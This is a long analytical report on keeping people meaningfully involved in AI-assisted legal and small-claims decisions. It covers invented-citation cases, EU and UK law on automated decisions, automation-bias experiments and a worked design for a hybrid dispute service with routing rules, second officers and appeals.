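The appeal judges upheld the result because they found good reasons for it elsewhere. In another South African case, an official at the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration, which resolves employment disputes, relied on a judgment that does not exist when he allowed six dismissed postal workers to pursue their claims. The reference he gave led to a case about immigration and spousal visas. In October 2026, the Labour Court called his ruling a "nullity" because the law barred claims against the post office while it was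 in a rescue process, according to a later report in allAfrica's *South Africa*. The court said he appeared to have relied on AI.

In a third case, the Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees because its chairperson had cited several authorities that nobody could find. ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* reports that the judge had not determined where the citations came from. The chairperson had a chance to explain them but did not.

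### Why these cases give no error rate

As with accidents, a count of known errors doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings and judgments people have prepared with AI. Two thousand known cases would be alarming among 10,000 such documents, but much less so among 10 million. The count is also incomplete, because the databases contain only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about.

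Suppose the small-claims service's drafting tool cites a non-existent judgment in 100 of its 10,000 rulings a year. Respondents take part in only 20 per cent of claims, and someone checks the citations in half of those, so ten of the invented judgments are found. A manager who counted only those ten would think that one ruling in 1,000 was affected, when the true figure is one in 100. Of the 90 that go undetected, 80 are in claims where the respondent never took part.

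The number of known cases can also change while the error rate stays the same. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of court cases involving AI-generated errors fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, the tools may have improved, or judges may have grown tired of writing about a familiar problem. In Canada, the number of decisions rose from 104 in all of 2025 to 146 in less than nine months of 2026, which could reflect more errors, more use of AI or more thorough checking by courts.

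Invented cases are also unusually easy to detect, because one search shows that they don't exist. A chatbot's wrong summary of a real judgment is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the judgment and compare it with the summary. The databases may therefore contain a much smaller share of these subtler errors than of invented cases, and a tool that stopped inventing cases but still misdescribed real ones would seem to have solved the problem.

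The Los Angeles audit gives an error rate because the researchers examined a sample of cases whether or not anyone had complained. The 4 per cent figure is how often a busy court, working without the assistant, granted default judgments it should have refused. No comparable audit exists for rulings that judges prepared with a chatbot, so we can't tell from a count of AI's known mistakes whether courts make more errors with it than they did before.

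## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part rather than setting a maximum error rate, so a court can usually comply with them without an audit like the one in Los Angeles. The laws differ in what that person must do and in how easily others can check that the person did it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts special duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems and on organisations that use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, it must enable them to:

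- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- bring it to a safe stop.

The second item names automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. But the supplier only has to make awareness possible, so it could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual, even if overseers keep approving everything. Awareness may not help much anyway, since explaining these errors to Skitka's students reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Suppliers also don't set an officer's caseload or deadlines, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on suppliers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

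Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The article does not mention time to read the file, though "support" could reasonably include it.

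High-risk systems include those meant to help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 of the Act, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, extends this to alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It adds that a human must make the final decision. According to datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself change how a system is classified, so an organisation can't escape the category by having an official approve everything.

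The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists software that drafts small-claims decisions as an example of a high-risk system, so the invented small-claims service's drafting tool would be high-risk if the service operated in the EU. The triage system is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt software that only sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. It would not exempt software that also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff later review the recommendation, unless the checks are purely technical.

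Sorting claims by urgency may or may not be exempt. It does not decide who is right, but some of the 50 urgent claimants it misses may lose their cases because a time limit expires. If the triage system were exempt, Article 14 would require effective oversight of drafts that an officer is supposed to read anyway, but not of the claims that nobody opens.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law moved their start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities, so some courts may have longer to comply.

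### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

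The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

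The judges were worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By the same reasoning, a draft ruling could count as the decision if officers adopted nearly all drafts, whether or not they were careless. A loan applicant needs an explanation from whoever produced the score even if the lender thought hard before following it.

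The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify situations that do or don't qualify. The Act also relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions, so organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

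The 210 rulings that the small-claims service sent out over a weekend would almost certainly fail the UK test, including the one an officer had opened and doubted.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, if an online platform removes someone's post and they complain, "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide solely by automated means. Supervision could mean that a qualified person considers every complaint, or that one oversees a largely automated process. The ban on solely automated decisions favours the first reading, at least for complaints that the software would reject. Platforms must also publish how many of their original decisions they reversed after complaints, but that figure has the same weakness as an override rate.

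### Lawyers who delegate

Lawyers had duties to supervise other people's work long before they had to supervise software. In England and Wales, only authorised people such as solicitors may conduct litigation, and doing so without authorisation is a crime. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) describes a claim for unpaid legal fees that a law firm issued through Money Claims Online, a court website. Peter Middleton, the firm's head of commercial litigation, signed the details of the claim although he had no practising certificate. The defendants, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, objected.

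In September 2025 the High Court held in *Mazur* that someone in Middleton's position could not conduct litigation even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* notes that routine delegation in law firms might therefore have been criminal. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Its central holding was that an unauthorised person may perform any litigation task for an authorised person who keeps responsibility for it (quoted in Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026). Coupland (2026) reports that there will be no further appeal.

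A person who delegates a task must do more than sign it off to remain responsible for it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*, delegation also requires proper direction, management, supervision and control. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur* reports that Sir Colin Birss, one of the judges, wrote that how much is required depends on the task, with some work needing approval in advance and routine work needing less. The court left the details to the profession's regulators.

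*Mazur* concerned people, and it is unclear how far it applies to software. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, points out that the legislation does not settle when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts, in substance, to conduct part of the case. He doubts that a solicitor is really conducting the litigation if the system chooses the next step, writes the claim and triggers its filing, and the solicitor reviews its work only nominally.

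The American Bar Association's model rules, which US states adopt in their own versions, require lawyers who supervise non-lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the non-lawyers' conduct fits the lawyers' own obligations. The association's 2024 opinion on generative AI advised that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task, and that relying on output without appropriate checking could breach the duty of competence. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

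Checking the final output is enough for some tasks. If a solicitor has written the argument and used software only to improve the style, reading the result may be all the supervision needed. It is not enough when an important mistake does not show in the output. A solicitor can look up every case cited in a brief but may still not notice that the software left out the strongest precedent. Similarly, reading every claim the software drafts will not reveal a client whose enquiry it screened out. The solicitor has to deal with those mistakes earlier, through direction and management, for example with a rule that every enquiry near a time limit goes to a person.

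### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules can make matters worse. In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He also argued that governments use the promise of oversight to justify algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend, so oversight that doesn't work can do harm by making a poor system acceptable.

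The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

The first step of Green's argument is too strong if it means that people can never do the job. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County investigated many calls that the faulty software had underrated, and law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But they had independent information or clear links to the evidence, so an organisation can't assume its own reviewers will do as well. Who has to prove that reviewers can do the job seems to matter more than whether people in general are capable of it.

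*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Green's proposal as a move to institutional oversight, where an institution must justify and evaluate a system and then obtain democratic approval for it. This would probably stop some bad systems, but it would also delay some good ones, and the people waiting might have only a hurried official in the meantime. Human review without AI can also be poor, as it was at the Los Angeles court, where staff missed nearly all the serious defects.

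Human review can also be worthwhile even if reviewers miss many errors. It gives the person affected a way to challenge the decision, and someone who has the authority to change it and can give reasons and take responsibility for them. For example, a claimant can show an official a photograph that the software did not use, which would not be possible with a more accurate program whose decisions could not be challenged.

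This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it gives little support for relying on challenges to correct mistakes. Suppose the small-claims service sent out all 10,000 draft rulings unread, and 1,000 of them were wrong. If 5 per cent of the people who received wrong rulings challenged them, and officials corrected every ruling challenged, 950 wrong rulings would stand.

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", which means trying to prevent harm and treat people fairly. The AI Act covers the first three, at least on paper. It is much vaguer about the fourth, which an employer can easily undermine. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016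 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

Even well-informed professionals may put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS cites a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to prioritise their company's interests and were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. Training them to recognise automation bias would not solve this problem.

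### The person who absorbs the blame

An overseer who can't prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Datoo has a similar worry about lawyers and compares them to a fuse, which burns out when something goes wrong but doesn't direct the current.

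In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not criminally charge the company. She bore some of the blame because she could have watched the road. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and Uber was in a better position than she was to plan for that.

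The officer whose draft went out on a Sunday has a much stronger defence. If the ruling carried her name, the claimant would naturally blame her, even though a manager had chosen the 48-hour limit and the software had changed mode after she last looked. Laws that require a named overseer make it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but they can also make it easy to stop investigating once that person is found. The EDPS recommends that an organisation investigate the design, workload and procedures behind a failure before it blames the operator.

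### What records can prove

An inspector can verify some of these duties from documents alone. Others depend on what reviewers do when the system is wrong.

| Duty | What records can show | What only performance can show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and inform people (AI Act) | Whether the organisation did so | – |
| Assign competent people with authority (AI Act) | Names, training and written powers | Whether they recognise a wrong output and change it |
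| Enable awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Warnings and courses | Whether reviewers follow less wrong advice |
| Involve a person meaningfully (UK) | Who acted, when, and what was on the screen | Whether that person's judgement could change the outcome |
| Supervise delegated legal work | Instructions, approvals and notes of checks | Whether the checks find mistakes |

Documentation of human oversight is often thin. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. A chart can show who is supposed to oversee the system, but not whether they have the competence or authority to do it. The harder duties also lack a settled standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains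 difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Records can disprove meaningful review more easily than they can prove it. If a log shows that one officer approved 210 rulings in 35 minutes, she averaged ten seconds on each and can't have read the files. But an average of ten minutes would not prove that she had read them or would have noticed a mistake. To find out whether she notices mistakes, the service would have to give her some cases where it already knew the answer.

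## How to combine software and human decision-makers in a dispute service

Even when the law requires real human involvement, a dispute service must still decide when officers see the software's answer, which cases must go to them and who hears appeals. Experiments suggest that these choices affect how many of the software's mistakes go uncorrected.

In human-anchored hybrid oversight, software sorts, searches or drafts, while a named person has the power, time and evidence to decide. Gaube and colleagues call oversight of decisions in single cases real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A service needs both, because an officer who corrects the same mistake 40 times has helped 40 claimants, but the next claimant still depends on her noticing it again.

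### One claim from intake to appeal

Take the £600 deposit claim at the small-claims service. Suppose the claimant is a tenant, her landlord kept the deposit because of a stained carpet, and her photograph shows the carpet clean on the day she left. In a hybrid service, her claim could go through seven steps:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
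| Intake | Asks when the problem arose and works out possible time limits | A clerk phones anyone who asks for help | The form and attachments |
| Routing | Applies fixed rules about which claims need special attention | A named officer accepts the claim | The rule that applied, and why |
| Preparation | Collects the landlord's reply and indexes the papers | The officer checks that nothing is missing | Every document, including any the software could not read |
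| First decision | Stores its own recommendation out of sight | The officer chooses an outcome and writes two sentences of reasons | The index and originals, but no recommendation |
| Comparison | Compares the two outcomes | If they differ, a second officer decides | The same papers, but neither outcome |
| Ruling | Drafts a ruling from the deciding officer's reasons | That officer corrects it and sends it | The draft, with links to the originals |
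| Appeal | Copies the parties' papers into a new file | A third officer decides afresh | The papers, then the ruling, but no other software output |

The software can't interpret the photograph, so it recommends rejecting the claim. The officer opens the photograph because the index lists it as unread, and decides for the tenant. A second officer then reads the file without knowing which side the software and the first officer each favoured. If she also favours the tenant, the first officer sends the ruling. If she favours the landlord, the landlord wins and she signs the ruling, so that it carries the name of the person who decided. The claim waits at every step until someone acts.

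The officer's two sentences of reasons matter because a drafting tool can write a plausible ruling for either side. If she has already stated why the tenant should win, she can tell whether the draft relies on the same reasons.

### Whether the officer or the software goes first

Services usually show officers a recommendation and let them confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested having people judge first. They asked 150 people in Spain to assess defendants' guilt in three criminal cases, using witness statements and advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the advice gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the advice first.

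The more accurate group had not yet received any advice, so this is weaker support for judging first than it seems. Once these people saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43 per cent were right, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same stage. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong advice outright, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

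People who judge a case before seeing the software's advice are also less accurate when the software is right. In the first two cases, 63 per cent of people who had seen the advice were right both times, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not.

An experiment with trainee teachers was more encouraging. According to *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainees who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat a misleading one in their final teaching plan. Those who saw the misleading recommendation first did worse than a group without AI. The trainees who judged first had to write both a plan and a rationale, whereas Agudo's participants only picked one of three options. Writing down reasons may have made the first judgement harder to abandon, although the two experiments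 differ in many other ways.

The service could also show the software's answer only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people followed advice less under this arrangement. They kept their right answer 84 per cent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and kept their wrong answer 41 per cent of the time when it rightly contradicted them. Overall, they did not perform significantly better or worse than people who received advice in the ordinary way.

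The small-claims officer and the software must each reach a recommendation without seeing the other's. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of medical diagnosis in which one group of doctors wrote their own answers and then pasted them into an AI system for a second opinion. This may start a useful discussion, but it can also make the system's opinion depend on the doctor's. The software should therefore store its recommendation before the officer enters hers.

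People may also find a decision more acceptable if the human decision-maker judges the case before seeing the software's answer. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to doctors using AI for diagnosis disappeared if the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the AI's. The participants were responding to imaginary consultations, and a landlord who has just lost £600 in a real dispute may be harder to reassure.

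### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help an officer without recommending an outcome. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this approach in mental health crises, with 438 clinicians and 516 other people deciding whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

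The participants had no bias for the AI to correct, so the experiment favoured the type of output they could most easily ignore. If a flag is easy to ignore, officers may also ignore it when it is correct. The result still suggests that a program should show "the tenancy ended on 3 May" rather than "reject" when its facts are reliable but its recommendation is doubtful.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) takes this idea further by proposing support built around the possibilities a person is considering. It criticises tools that withhold a recommendation but still explain only the machine's decision. In the deposit claim, a tool of the proposed kind might list the evidence that the carpet was clean beside the evidence that it was stained. The officer would still have to look for anything missing from both lists, because the program's choice of evidence can mislead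 even when it recommends nothing.

### Forced reflection and explanations

Some designers let the software recommend an outcome but add cognitive forcing functions, which are measures meant to make people think before they accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these measures with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds to see it, and some had to click a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

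| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice, and it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its explanation at once, but about 67 per cent with forced reflection. If this small drop was real, it cancelled most of the gain from forced reflection when the AI was wrong.

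Participants found the forced designs more complex than the simple explanations. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, so a service that chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred might pick the one with which they catch the fewest mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forced reflection helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. This difference was clearest when people had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove.

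Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Explaining only part of the AI's solution made people rely less on wrong suggestions than giving no explanation, but explaining all of it worked better still. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A compulsory 30-second wait on 10,000 claims would take only 83 hours a year, but officers might read their email during the wait instead of reviewing the claim.

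The good result for full explanations seems to conflict with the 8 per cent in the meal experiment, but the difference may be in how easily people could check the explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Anyone can follow a highlighted path through a network and add up its length. In the meal experiment, the explanation gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for the suggested replacements, but the AI's mistake was failing to recognise an ingredient on the plate. People who took the figures as a sign of competence would have trusted the AI more without checking whether it had recognised the ingredients.

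An explanation should point the officer to evidence she can check faster than she could decide the claim herself. She can verify "The landlord admits receiving £600 (letter, page 2)" in seconds, but she has to read the whole file to verify "There is no evidence of the carpet's condition". Recommendations to reject a claim often depend on the absence of evidence, which makes them harder to check than recommendations to accept one. The Los Angeles court assistant linked its findings to the file to make them quicker to check, though a link can't show what the software overlooked.

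### A second officer for disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied the arrangement that decides the deposit claim, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person settles any disagreement. They used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. For each case, they calculated how often the arrangement would have produced the right answer. In all ten datasets, it did better than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

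The advantage came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted people's first answers, they took its advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a second person who had not yet committed to an answer agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers less often, 47 per cent of the time compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. But the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

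The comparison is slightly unfair, because the arrangement needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while the people who received advice worked alone. Berger and colleagues also only simulated the arrangement, by combining judgements that people had made separately. Real officers might put less effort into a first decision if they expected a colleague to catch their mistakes.

If h is the share of claims that each officer gets right, a is the share the software gets right, and all their mistakes are independent, then

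accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers claims where officer and software are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second officer resolves correctly. With the earlier figures of 80 per cent for an officer and 90 per cent for the software, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80.0% |
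| Officer decides, then sees the software's answer and may change hers | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 90.0% |
| Second officer settles disagreements | 92.8% |
| The same, if second officers perform as in the ten sets of data | 88.5% |

The second row assumes that officers respond to advice as people did in Berger's data. The last row is the most worrying because its result is worse than the software's alone. It uses the 71 and 47 per cent from the data instead of assuming that a second officer is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of the software's advice. People often get the same cases wrong as software does, so two officers and a program provide less protection than three independent judges would. The calculation is crude because it mixes percentages from different tasks, but it shows how much the result depends on independence.

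Officers and the software would disagree on 26 per cent of claims, or 2,600 a year. If the second officer needs 30 minutes for each claim, the work would take 1,300 hours a year. The arrangement in the last row would produce about 400 fewer wrong rulings a year than letting one officer revise her decision, with a little over three hours of work for each wrong ruling avoided.

### Claims the software must pass on

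The arrangement above works only for claims that reach an officer, and some claims need more than one person to read the papers. The service should therefore have routing rules that the triage system can't override. A separate program should apply them, using simple facts from the parties or staff. The triage system may add claims to an officer's list but never remove them.

The volumes and times below are invented, like the rest of the service's figures:

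| Rule | What triggers it | Extra work | Claims a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent deadline | A time limit falls within 14 days, or the claimant doesn't know the relevant date | Same-day check, 10 minutes | 600 | 100 |
| Vulnerable party | Either party asks for help, or a member of staff is concerned | Phone call, 30 minutes | 500 | 250 |
| Novel law | A party or officer raises a point that no earlier ruling covers | Research by a senior officer, 2 hours | 100 | 200 |
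| Disputed credibility | The parties contradict each other about a fact that could decide the claim | Call with both parties, 40 minutes | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Proposed rejection on eligibility | The software proposes to turn a claim away | Fresh check, 15 minutes | 800 | 200 |

The deposit claim would trigger the credibility rule if the landlord replied that the tenant took her photograph a month before she left. Nothing in the file would show whom to believe, so an officer would question them both.

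Suppose 30 of the 50 urgent claims the triage system misses involve a time limit that the claimant can work out from a simple question. The deadline rule would send all 30 to a person and take only 100 hours a year. The other 20 would still depend on someone opening the file in time.

Checking eligibility is harder than it looks, because an officer who receives only proposed rejections will soon realise that the software has proposed rejecting every claim they see. The service could hide this by mixing in 800 claims that the software proposes to accept, which would add 200 hours of work. Without those claims, following the rules takes 1,750 hours a year, equal to one officer working seven hours a day for 250 days.

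Settling disagreements adds the 1,300 hours above. If the service also hears 300 appeals a year and each takes 90 minutes, the appeals add another 450. The total is 3,500 hours, or two officers on top of the present five. Better searching and drafting software would offset some of this. If it saved 12 minutes on each claim, officers would gain 2,000 hours, and the service would need slightly less than one extra officer. A manager can't adopt all of these safeguards and also use the software to reduce the number of officers.

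Officers also have to be willing to do the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. An officer who decides claims and discusses the difficult ones with a colleague has more of what they wanted than one who approves drafts all day.

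### An appeal that starts from the evidence

The officer who hears an appeal should not have seen the software's output. Otherwise, a summary that left out a photograph, for example, could mislead her in the same way it misled the first officer. But she can't avoid the output entirely, because she has to read the ruling under appeal, which the software drafted.

As a workable compromise, the appeal officer can read the parties' papers and the grounds of appeal first, and record a provisional outcome with reasons before she opens the ruling. If she then changes her mind, she explains why. Agudo's participants readily shifted their judgments after they saw wrong advice, so a colleague should look at the file if she moves towards the ruling without explanation. She should also be able to hear the parties and accept new evidence, because a fresh reading of an incomplete file may repeat the original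 mistake.

The ruling should include plain instructions for appealing, with the deadline and the cost. A person should be able to appeal by saying "you ignored my photograph", without having to identify a legal error.

### Three services compared with this design

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that both parties agreed to have decided on documents alone. As the association described the process, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the software summarises each side's position, and the parties confirm or correct the summary. The software then evaluates the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it.

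Letting the parties correct the summary is an excellent safeguard, and the small-claims service should copy it, because the tenant would notice a missing photograph faster than any officer. Restricting the service to documents also keeps out many disputes about credibility. Its weak point is the finished draft in favour of one side that the arbitrator receives. Unless the arbitrator has already read the submissions and reached a view, this is a recommendation-first arrangement. US courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, so a party who thinks the arbitrator trusted the draft too much normally can't get a fresh decision from a court.

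British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal in Canada that began taking small claims in 2017, uses software mainly at the start of the process. Its Solution Explorer asks people about their problem, gives them legal information and directs them to the right application form. The parties can then negotiate, and a case manager tries to help them settle. If they can't, a tribunal member decides the case. The software gives the member no recommended outcome to defer to.

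The tribunal's main risk under this design comes earlier, when someone misunderstands a question, concludes that they have no claim and leaves, so there is no file for anyone to review. Offering a phone call on the last screen would help. A dissatisfied party in a small claim can seek judicial review, but the court examines whether the tribunal made a serious enough error rather than simply deciding the claim again.

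Garfield AI, a law firm in England that helps creditors recover small debts, acts for one side of a dispute rather than deciding it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025. It said that the system would need the client's approval before taking a step and would not propose case law, and that named solicitors would remain accountable. The restriction on case law removes the obvious opportunity for the system to invent cases. Client approval is a weaker safeguard against legal errors, because someone who uses the firm because they can't write a claim may not notice a mistake in one.

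One of its founders, Philip Young, said at the time that he was checking everything the system produced and planned to move to checking samples. This is sensible for routine letters once the firm knows its error rate. But if solicitors check one letter in ten, chosen at random, about nine in ten mistakes will go out. Sampling reveals faults that the firm can fix for later clients, but it gives less protection to the client whose letter nobody read. By the standard of the routing rules, a solicitor should still read every letter near a time limit and every refusal to take a case.

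### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

The best evidence against combining software and human decision-makers is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an officer does when she accepts or rejects a claim.

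People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI identified 73 per cent of fake hotel reviews, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For pictures of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

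Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors. The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone.

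These averages are a good reason to doubt that adding a reviewer will improve a system that already outperforms people, but they are weaker evidence against hybrid services in general. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and Berger's results suggest that this is a poor way to combine the two. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, but the finding fits a service where software finds documents and calculates interest while officers judge credibility.

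A service also has to know which of the two is better before choosing one. Software that scored well on old files may not do as well on next year's claims.

However, the objection is right if the software is accurate enough. In the arrangement with a second officer, people overrule the software only when two officers independently agree that it is wrong. If each officer is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of claims and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time (64 out of 68). If the software is right more often than that, letting them overrule it lowers accuracy. With software that was right 98 per cent of the time, the arrangement would get about 95 per cent of claims right and produce 264 more wrong rulings a year than the software alone.

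### When to automate fully, or not at all

Full automation with an appeal is the better choice if the law allows it, the service has tested the software on recent cases and found it more accurate than officers, and the people affected will notice mistakes and can easily have them corrected. Calculating interest on a debt that the respondent admits is a good example. Both parties can check the sum, the right answer does not depend on whom an officer believes, and mistakes are easy to correct. Some mistakes would stand because nobody reported them, but an officer who rechecked every calculation by hand might introduce more.

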